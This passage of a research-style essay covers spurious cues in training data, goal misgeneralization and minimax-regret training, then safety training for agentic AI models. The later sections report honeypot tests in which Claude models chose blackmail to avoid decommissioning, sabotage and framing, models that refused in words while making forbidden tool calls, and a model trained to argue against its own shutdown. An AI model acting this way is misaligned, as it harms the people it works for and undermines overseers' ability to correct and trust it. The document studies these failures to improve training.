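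Yates's remedy was the factorial design, in which every variety is grown at every level of fertilizer. If the two factors don't interact, each plot counts toward both comparisons, so little is lost by studying them together. If they do interact, only the factorial design reveals it. In an experiment on peas, nitrogen raised the total yield by 47.8 without potash but by only 19.6 with it. Two researchers who had each fixed potash at a different level would have disagreed about nitrogen even though both had measured its effect correctly.

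Crossing the factors on the list can leave other factors correlated with them. Yates describes a barley field that Rothamsted laid out in 1852, with mineral fertilizers in strips along the field and forms of nitrogen in strips across it, so that every combination occurred. All four plots fertilized with rape cake did better than all four without nitrogen. But the nitrogen strips ran in order from one end of the field to the other, and a gradual change in the soil would have produced the same result. Fisher dealt with such unlisted factors by assigning treatments to plots at random.

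Training data can have the same problem as the barley field. A developer might include both harmful and harmless requests, with and without access to tools, but have one contractor write all the harmful requests that involve tools. The contractor's style would then predict harm as reliably as the soil could have predicted yield.

### Mice in matched laboratories

Animal researchers have tried both fixing conditions and varying them, with mixed results. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* describes an experiment in which Crabbe and others tried to match everything they could across three North American laboratories, down to the kind of gloves and the day the mice were shipped. The animals' behavior still differed greatly between laboratories. BMJ's *Why standardisation threatens reproducibility* (2018) argues that this is to be expected, since laboratories inevitably differ in, for example,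 their staff and the animals' microbes. It recommends that researchers deliberately vary conditions within each study.

Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*. The team, which included Hanno Würbel, a critic of standardization, had already published two studies in favor of varying conditions. Critics objected that the first only regrouped old data and that varying conditions might be impractical. In the second, four repetitions of an experiment agreed almost perfectly when just two factors were varied. The new study used six laboratories and 384 mice of two strains. Each laboratory compared the strains twice, once with all mice the same age and in the same kind of cage, and once with two ages crossed with two kinds of cage equipment.

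The varied design helped only a little. Differences between the strains were somewhat more consistent across laboratories (p = 0.049), but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after the team accounted for cage position (p = 0.076). The laboratories disagreed substantially under both designs. In the uniform design, for example, one strain stretched out to investigate a raised maze more often than the other in Giessen but less often in Munich.

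The likely reason is that the laboratories differed in much more than age and cage equipment. Each still had its own combination of food, bedding, lighting, handling and experimenters. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* reports better results from spreading tests over time, which may vary several such conditions together. A developer who varies two convenient features of a prompt has much the same problem as Richter and colleagues, since dozens of other features may still identify the dataset.

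Some evidence also supports standardization. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* found that laboratories using a common protocol disagreed about the effects of some treatments, but it also cites a study of drugs in mice in which a common protocol greatly reduced the variation between laboratories. The equivalent for training data is to make a condition identical across all the pooled datasets, for instance by converting every conversation to one format. The format then carries no information about which dataset a conversation came from. But because the format never varies, the learned behavior may depend on it, as refusals did on the chat format in the earlier example.

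### Minimal pairs

A developer can also break a correlation one example at a time, by editing each example just enough to change its correct label. The original and the edited version form a minimal pair, and training data expanded with these edited versions is called counterfactually augmented data.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik et al., 2019) applied the method to a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is "two dogs are running on a beach", the hypothesis "the animals are outdoors" follows. Changing "on a beach" to "through a kitchen" makes the same hypothesis false. Models had been relying on the wording of hypotheses, and a model given only the hypotheses reached 69% accuracy on the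 original test. After retraining on the original and edited examples together, it reached 44%, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels.

Models that saw both sentences improved on edited examples:

| Training data | Accuracy on original examples | Accuracy on edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited examples | 73.5% | 67.1% |
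| 500,000 original examples | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on the mixture of 8,300 examples gave slightly better results on edited examples than training on sixty times as many original ones, but much worse results on the originals. Part of the advantage on edited examples may come from familiarity with the way people edit sentences. The benefit was also specific to the part of the example that people had edited. Training on edited premises alone gave 66.3% accuracy on edited premises but 50.1% on edited hypotheses, and training on edited hypotheses alone gave nearly the reverse.

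*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), a follow-up on the same task, tested models on data from other sources. Adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and it sometimes made models less robust to examples designed to be difficult. The gains rose with the variety of word sequences in the data. The paper concludes that if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, paying people to edit training data under the usual instructions has no obvious value, but it still recommends edited examples for tests.

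Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace such disappointing results to edits that are too narrow. For example, suppose an editor turns the harmful request "How do I poison my neighbor's dog?" into "How do I poison the rats in my cellar?", and makes all the other pairs by changing the target and keeping the verb. Every verb now appears equally often with both labels, so training pushes the model to ignore verbs and go by the target. Going by the target works for "poison", but the model may then help someone who asks how to torture the rats. Crossing removes the predictive value of any feature the edit leaves unchanged, including those that belong to the intended rule.

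Editors' habits can also add new cues. If editors usually make a request harmless by inserting the word "legally", the word will predict harmlessness in the edited data, but a user with bad intentions can insert it too.

Looser edits avoid some of this. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite texts to express the opposite sentiment while keeping them broadly similar to the originals, which allowed larger and more natural changes. Training on the rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. But a looser edit changes several things at once, so a single pair no longer isolates the feature that changed the label. A developer then needs many pairs that differ in different ways.

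### When every example with tools is harmless

Suppose one team gives the assistant's developer 5,000 chats for safety training, half of them with harmful requests, and another team supplies 5,000 ordinary agent tasks. The combined data has no harmful requests to an agent, so the developer faces the same problem as the robot researchers.

| | Chat, no tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2,500 | 0 |
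| Harmless request | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The rule "help whenever there are tools, and otherwise judge the request" fits all 10,000 examples. Ī between tools and harmfulness is only 0.34 because chat requests can be harmful or harmless, but the measure averages over both settings and so understates the danger in the setting with tools.

Adding more chats and ordinary agent tasks, however varied, would leave the upper right cell empty and could strengthen the cue. Each new tool description or file listing that appears only in agent tasks is one more sign that the request is harmless, and a model that missed one sign could rely on another.

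To fill the cell, the developer needs harmful requests to an agent and harmless requests that match them. In one such pair, the agent has the same inbox, tools and system prompt, but the user asks it to send the payroll file to the company's accountant in one case and to a private address "before anyone notices" in the other. The pairs should differ from one another in many ways, for the same reasons that narrow edits failed. The same writers should produce both halves of each pair, and the developer should assign details such as company names and inbox length at random. Otherwise, the new cases will introduce spurious cues of their own.

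The bridge experiment gives some hope that training on one kind of harm could cover several. A developer could add fraud cases and matched harmless cases in both settings, then test whether the agent also refuses to help with stalking or sabotage. The robot only had to learn that instructions matter from either camera, but an agent has to recognize harm that may be spread over several files and steps, so the transfer could well be weaker.

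A simple check before training can find some of the remaining cues. The developer deletes the user's request from each example and trains a small classifier to predict the label from everything else. The developer should look at the classifier's predicted probabilities as well as its accuracy. On the 10,000 examples above, always guessing "harmless" is right 75% of the time, and knowing about the tools does not improve accuracy, because "harmless" is still as good a guess as any in the chats. But the predicted probability of "harmful" would fall from 25% overall to zero whenever tools are present. The classifier ought to have some success where the context affects the right answer. For example, if the inbox contains a court order to preserve the customer records, a request to delete them is harmful because of the inbox. Someone therefore has to read the examples to tell such legitimate evidence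 from a cue.

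## How many distinguishing cases training needs

To fill the empty cell in the assistant's data, the developer has to write and label harmful requests to an agent. This takes work, so it would help to know how few are enough. The best measurements come from simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. Researchers can set exactly what share of the levels separates the intended goal from a proxy goal, then see which goal the trained agent pursues.

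### Random textures and lighting

Training on randomly generated conditions is common in robotics, where it is called domain randomization. Engineers often train robots in a simulator because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can be dangerous, but simulated pictures and physics never quite match reality. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) rendered hundreds of thousands of crude, unrealistic pictures of objects on a table, each with random textures, lights, clutter and camera position, and trained a network to locate the objects. On real webcam photographs, the network's error averaged about 1.5 cm.

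Domain randomization also uses the crossed design, but it samples combinations at random instead of covering them all. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains that this encourages the network to ignore properties, such as texture, that don't affect the right answer.

Engineers still have to choose what to randomize and how widely. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five factors and found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter. Varying all five worked best. Tobin and colleagues had kept the table height fixed. Very wide ranges often produce overly cautious movement in humanoid robots, according to *FADA* (2026). One way to manage the difficulty is to widen the ranges as the robot improves. According to *What Transfers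 in Robot Learning?* (2026), this extended the method to a robot hand that handled a real Rubik's Cube.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all.

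*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found similar results across 16 games, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In the same paper, agents trained on levels in a fixed order seemed to become competent at the first several, but when the order was random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing general about the game.

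Such numbers measure an agent's skill but don't show which goal it has learned. If the coin is always at the far right end of the level, an agent that pursues the coin gets the same reward as one that just runs to the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

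The agent's failure to pursue the coin is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The designers had specified the reward correctly, since it always came from reaching the coin. The agent scored badly on that same reward in the test.

The variety of the levels contributed to the failure. An agent trained on a handful of levels tends to memorize moves and get stuck on others. Training on 100,000 levels, none of which was a distinguishing case, made this agent good at getting through unfamiliar levels, which enabled it to reach the wrong place in them. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization.

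When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped further. But 2% is not a general threshold. In another of their games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the mouse kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Many of these levels were distinguishing cases in principle, but heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese.

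### Why a small share may not be enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of the problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than some margin C short of the best possible return on the true goal. If the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

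Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share in deployment. Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so assume it finds one whose average return is within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. This ε is the optimization slack. The first theorem is that if

α ≤ ε

then training can return a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short on the true goal. The proof is short. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the slack.

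The alternative is to train against the worst case. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return that π gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax regret training looks for the policy that does best against an adversary who chooses the mix of levels, Λ, to make average regret as high as possible:

minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

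The second theorem is that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training mix. A policy that acts optimally in every level has no regret, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of it therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix. This assumes the agent can see the whole level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

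In a small numerical example, reaching the cheese is worth 1, there is no discount for delay, and α = 1%, β = 90% and ε = 0.02. One policy always goes to the corner. The other tries to reach the cheese but fails 2% of the time in every level.

| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese, clumsily |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average return in deployment | 0.10 | 0.98 |
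| Worst-case regret | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Both policies are within the slack on average return, and the policy that ignores the cheese has a slightly higher average. Only the clumsy policy is within the slack on worst-case regret.

By the same calculation, α > ε is not always enough. Suppose a policy follows the proxy in a fraction q of the distinguishing levels and loses L on average in each. Its average loss in training is α × q × L. With α = 10%, L = 1 and the same slack, the policy could still go to the corner in a fifth of the distinguishing levels. If each mistake lowered the score by only 0.1, the share of distinguishing levels would have to exceed 20% just to rule out a policy that always follows the proxy. Distinguishing cases therefore have to be more common when the wrong behavior barely lowers the score.

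The first theorem describes what training may return. What it actually returns also depends on which behavior the network learns more easily, as with the keyword rule.

Minimax regret resembles GroupDRO, which minimizes the error of the worst group, but its adversary searches for bad levels without group labels. Comparing the agent's return with the best possible return is also important. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked only for low returns, in most runs it filled about 80% of its collection with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can score in such a maze, so the agents learned little, even about ordinary levels.

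### Thresholds in three mazes

Experiments tested the theory in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The baseline was domain randomization, which here means drawing levels at random from a fixed mix. The last column gives the approximate share at which agents trained with domain randomization began to pursue the intended goal reliably.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
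|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In absolute terms, 10% is a lot of levels. If each of the 256 games running in parallel drew a new level in every round of training, a run of 200 million steps used about 1.6 million levels. An agent trained with 1% distinguishing levels would then have played about 16,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and agents at that share still misgeneralized. The other 99% of its experience rewarded going to the corner. If a developer has a fixed number of distinguishing cases, adding ordinary data lowers their share and could undo their effect.

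The threshold also depends on how prominent the cue is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers marked the dish's position on six of them but the cheese's on only one. When they marked the dish on only one grid as well, agents were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Each additional grid marking the dish made random training more likely to fail. The chat format may be a similarly prominent cue, so the 1% figure is probably not a reliable guide for developers of assistants. In the 1,000 refusal cases, 5% are exceptions to the keyword rule. That share falls between the thresholds in the table, but there is no reason to expect refusals and mazes to have the same threshold.

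Longer training helped somewhat, as the theory would predict if more training reduces the slack. When 0.1% of the levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, longer training had diminishing returns, and even 1.5 billion steps on random levels did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

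### Selecting levels by regret

Those methods are forms of unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm chooses training levels as the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit the regret-based version to Dennis and others in 2020. The simpler of the two methods they tested keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels from the original mix, has the agent play them, estimates the regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent then trains on levels from the buffer. If the agent always heads for the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret and accumulate in the buffer.

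The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. This lets it turn one rare level into many similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. When given exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, which is about 16 levels in a whole run by the rough count above. With no distinguishing levels, regret-based selection had no such levels to favor and failed, as random training did. When edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, ACCEL succeeded even if it started with no distinguishing levels, because it could create them.

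Selection roughly doubled the running time in the two cheese games because the agent has to play many levels just to measure its regret in them. The extra time is a small drawback if distinguishing cases are expensive to produce.

The exact regret values came from an algorithm that solved each maze, which is impossible for most real tasks. The practical substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. This estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests, where a mouse needs a key for each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that tries to collect every key wastes time.

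Suppose the mouse could open all three chests in such a level but has never opened more than one. Its best return so far equals its current return, so its estimated regret is zero, even though it is missing two chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that underestimates like this led the adversary to choose unhelpful levels, because a mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance when chests are rare. In this game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random levels. Its greater freedom to edit levels seems to have hurt its results by giving it more ways to fill the buffer with unhelpful ones.

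The same problem could affect an assistant. If a model has never detected that a harmless-looking series of agent tasks adds up to fraud, its best past score on such tasks is no higher than its current one, and selecting tasks by estimated regret would skip them. Someone would need to supply an example of the right behavior or a separate estimate of what a good response could score.

All these agents saw the distinguishing cases alongside the ordinary ones. Adding them in a later round of training might not work as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one colored shape in a maze and then, in most cases, a different one. Tests with pairs of objects showed that agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, such as color, the agents also learned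 to value the new feature much less. But in the runs behind these findings, each training maze contained only the current goal, so the second stage did not train agents to stop pursuing the first. A developer whose later data includes cases where the old proxy is wrong should expect the proxy to persist less, but would be wise to measure this.

### Many tasks in a narrow range

The CoinRun agent had plenty of levels, but they covered only one position of the coin. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied number and range separately. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Each input in their main experiment contained up to 50 pairs of x and y, where x is a list of ten numbers and

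y = w · x

The list w defines the task, and the model must infer w from the earlier pairs to predict the last y. Treated as a vector, every w has length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks within an angle φ of one fixed direction, so at φ = 180° the training tasks covered the whole sphere.

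When the training range was narrower than about 120°, the models did well on new tasks within it and worse on tasks outside it. At about 120° and above, they did about equally well on all tasks, including those almost opposite the center of the range, so they had learned a general method from an incomplete set of tasks.

A range of 120° around the center covers 75% of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of one in ten dimensions, which is more than the angle suggests. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions as in ten, so the share of possible tasks that training covers doesn't determine it. The distance to the nearest training task may be a better guide. At 120°, no task on the sphere is more than 60° from some training task.

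Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks drawn from ranges of different widths. With too few tasks, models memorized them and failed even on new tasks within the range, much like Cobbe and colleagues' agents trained on too few levels. With many tasks from a narrow range, models handled new tasks within that range but failed outside it, much like the agent that ran past the coin. Models succeeded everywhere only when they had both enough tasks and a wide enough range.

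Narrow training also had an advantage. When an input contained only a few examples, the specialized models predicted better within their range than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for such problems, because they had in effect learned which answers to expect. A developer who is certain that a system will stay within a known range has some reason to train it narrowly.

The 120° figure applies only to one setup. The threshold rose to about 135° when the team added noise to y or turned the task into classification, and it was about 60° and 135° in two nonlinear versions. Changing the number of layers made no difference. More importantly for safety training, these tasks contained no proxy. The equation had the same form everywhere, and nothing in training rewarded a different rule. The experiment shows how widely training examples may need to be spread for a model to learn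 a general method, but a model could learn that method and still use it for the wrong goal.

### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

The theorems guarantee good behavior only as measured by the training reward. In a maze, a few lines of code can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such corner cases.

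Errors are likely in distinguishing cases because the usual signs of a right answer stop working. A reviewer who has learned to associate blunt words with harm may make the same mistake as the model. Sometimes the designers have not even decided what the right answer is. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers meant "line" and not "yellow thing", and the training reward was consistent with both. Designers also cannot count on networks to resolve the ambiguity predictably. This agent usually followed color, but Brown and Young's agents were guided more by shape.

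In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the term "specification uncertainty" for a designer's uncertainty about which reward function captures their own preferences. A designer who has had almost no time to think has this uncertainty even if they know all the relevant facts. Marklund and colleagues assume that enough time would in principle resolve it. Developers are least likely to have spent that time on rare cases.

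Selecting cases by regret can make a small number of such errors much more influential, as can the methods that give extra weight to a first model's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 mazes include 100 distinguishing ones, ten of which mistakenly reward the mouse for reaching the corner. Under random selection, these ten make up 0.1% of training. But once the mouse has learned to go to the cheese, its measured regret is high in these ten mazes and zero in the other 9,990, so the adversary concentrates on the ten. The second theorem then works against the developer, because a policy with low regret under the mistaken reward has to go to the corner in those mazes.

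Random scoring errors cause a different problem for the practical regret estimate, because it relies on the highest return recorded. Suppose an automatic grader gives full marks to a bad response 5% of the time. After 50 bad responses to the same task, there is a 92% chance that at least one has received full marks. The estimate then counts full marks as achievable, even if the task is impossible, so training keeps returning to that task.

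As a precaution, people can review the cases with the highest regret before the model trains on them. In the maze example, they would check ten mazes instead of 10,000. The model and the reward disagree in these cases, and either may be wrong. This review cannot catch errors on which they agree. If the reward were wrong in all 100 distinguishing mazes, a mouse that always went to the corner would have no measured regret in any maze, so neither the adversary nor the reviewers would select those 100 for checking.

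## Safety training confined to chat or to test-like scenarios

Safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models took place almost entirely in chats without tools, so it barely covered agentic tool use. As agents, the models sometimes behaved very badly in honeypot evaluations, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. In the best-known one, a model with access to a company's email discovers that an employee plans to decommission it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

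Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehavior: safety training had accidentally rewarded it, training on other skills had generalized badly, or safety training had not covered these situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. They favor the last explanation. When they ran a scaled-down version of the alignment training on a smaller model, misbehavior in the honeypots fell only slightly and leveled off early. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more in a sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the safety training may have been tied partly to the Claude character rather than to the model itself.

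They also point out that misbehavior kept falling during reinforcement learning, though it should not have fallen if that training were the cause. But they ran this check on environments that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about training on coding or other skills.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The gap between chat and tool use also appears in models other than Claude 4. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, from different developers, in regulated fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported the protected clinical data. Even when the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorized, 219 such cases remained among several thousand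 runs.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, posing each request once in a plain chat and once with tools available. It counted how often a request that the model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, among requests refused in chat | Same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
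|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests in the versions with tools also mention specific tools, while those in the chat versions do not, so some of the difference could come from the wording rather than from access to tools.

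Neither experiment trained a model, so neither shows how much chat-only training carries over to tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this by fine-tuning open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then measuring how often the models fetched a web page to help with a harmful request. In three combinations of model and training recipe that kept ordinary tool use intact, the models fetched fewer pages but still fetched some. The training therefore transferred only partly, and this result comes from a single random seed.

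The results also show why counting tool calls is not enough. Before any such training, Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2%, mostly from information already stored in its weights.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the kind of scenario it was failing. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They sampled responses, had a second model discard any in which the assistant acted unethically, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, totaling 30 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model's average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell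 only from 22% to 15%.

That is a small effect for thousands of correct examples from almost the same situation. The examples may have taught the model little it didn't already do. If it misbehaved about as often in the training scenarios as in the tests, nearly four fifths of its responses would have passed the filter anyway. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similarly weak result with Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on synthetic tool-use transcripts made the model leak confidential information more often in agentic tests, and removing the harmful actions from the transcripts did not meaningfully lower the rate.

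Kutasov and colleagues then kept the scenarios and changed the responses. They added instructions to the system prompt when sampling the new responses and removed them before training. The most effective version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The model declined to misbehave in both the old and new responses, but it explained its reasons more fully in the new ones. In one, it noted that changing the performance data would be falsification, then planned to document the flawed criteria and raise the matter through proper channels.

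Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

They also tried training on good responses preceded by a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which lowered misbehavior further. These examples are distinguishing cases in the earlier sense, since following the system prompt and behaving well require different responses.

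Training so close to the test may improve the score without changing behavior much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that it did not improve results on a broader automated assessment, in which one model probes another for many kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on these scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

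### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient dataset, the advice on ethical dilemmas mentioned earlier, looked much less like the test. The assistant in it has no tools and no goal of its own to protect. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, suggests faster approval for reversible measures, and recommends bringing in the people who run the grid.

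Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior in the honeypots to about 1%, as low a rate as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. The model trained on the advice also did better on the broader assessment than models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like scenarios.

The team's ablations, which repeat the process with one step left out, suggest that the unfamiliar setting does not explain the improvement. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its responses to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. Skipping a separate step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

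| | Plainer responses | Responses revised or prompted to reason about ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test | 15% | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 19% | About 1% |

Arranged this way, the results resemble a factorial experiment in which the responses mattered a great deal and the setting mattered little, at least for the honeypots. But the cells also differ in other ways. The advice responses in the 19% cell had already benefited from an instruction to follow the constitution, while the test-like responses in the 15% cell had not. The datasets also differ in size, and only the advice was rewritten.

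Rewriting a response can add reasons, correct poor judgments, improve the writing and supply details of the constitution that the first draft missed, all at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that better answers make better training data. Distinguishing the two would require rewriting the same responses for quality without adding ethical reasons, then comparing the results in both settings. The broader assessment has the same problem, because the advice data differed from the test-like data in both setting and responses.

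de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the role of reasons independently on small models. They fine-tuned a model to put its final answers to math questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10.3% of those answers after training on examples alone. When each training response also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the figure rose to 94.5%.

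The control weakens this evidence. Replacing the reason with a sentence that only described the question as one of a larger set, without mentioning boxes, still produced 62.5%. Other filler sentences produced between 21.5% and 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Stating the rule clearly helped, but much of the gain in this experiment came from something other than the content of the reason.

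Their other experiments used fuller reasoning. Models expressed more concern for animals on new questions when their training responses explained why animal suffering matters than when the responses gave ordinary practical reasons for the same advice. Training on first-person reasons for staying in operation also made a model argue more strongly against its own shutdown. Because training on reasons can spread bad behavior as well as good, developers need to check the reasons as carefully as the actions.

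Learning to give good advice also may not make a model act well. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models which option a person in a difficult situation should choose, then put the models in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital administrator could falsify waiting times to secure a bonus that would save three jobs. OLMo-3-7B took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios screened for the comparison, more often than it did without the pressure.

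The gap between the models' judgments and their actions depended on training after pretraining. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 showed the gap, while Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same pretrained weights, showed no detectable gap. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the models' choices closer to their judgments. Part of the initial gap may therefore come from the format, because the models could reason before judging but had to reply with a single letter when acting. Still, the transfer from advice to action that Kutasov and colleagues found needs to be verified for each model.

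### Unused tools and longer system prompts

Kutasov and colleagues tested diversity more directly in reinforcement learning. Their original safety environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request, or an attempt to trick the model into complying, with a short system prompt or none. They made new versions that kept the user's message but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that would supposedly make the request acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person took part in every conversation.

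Mixing these versions with the original chats made the model improve on the honeypots somewhat faster. The effect was small but statistically significant.

For a developer whose training data has no harmful requests with tools present, this is about the easiest way to add some. The rule "help whenever there are tools" then no longer fits the data, and most of the existing labels still apply. But the model gets no training in refusing partway through a task or noticing harm spread across several files, which may be why the gain was small.

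The team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Testing all four combinations of the two changes would settle that. Improvement was faster, but the simpler environments might have reached the same score with more training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports broader gains at OpenAI from realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits.

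### Constitution documents and stories

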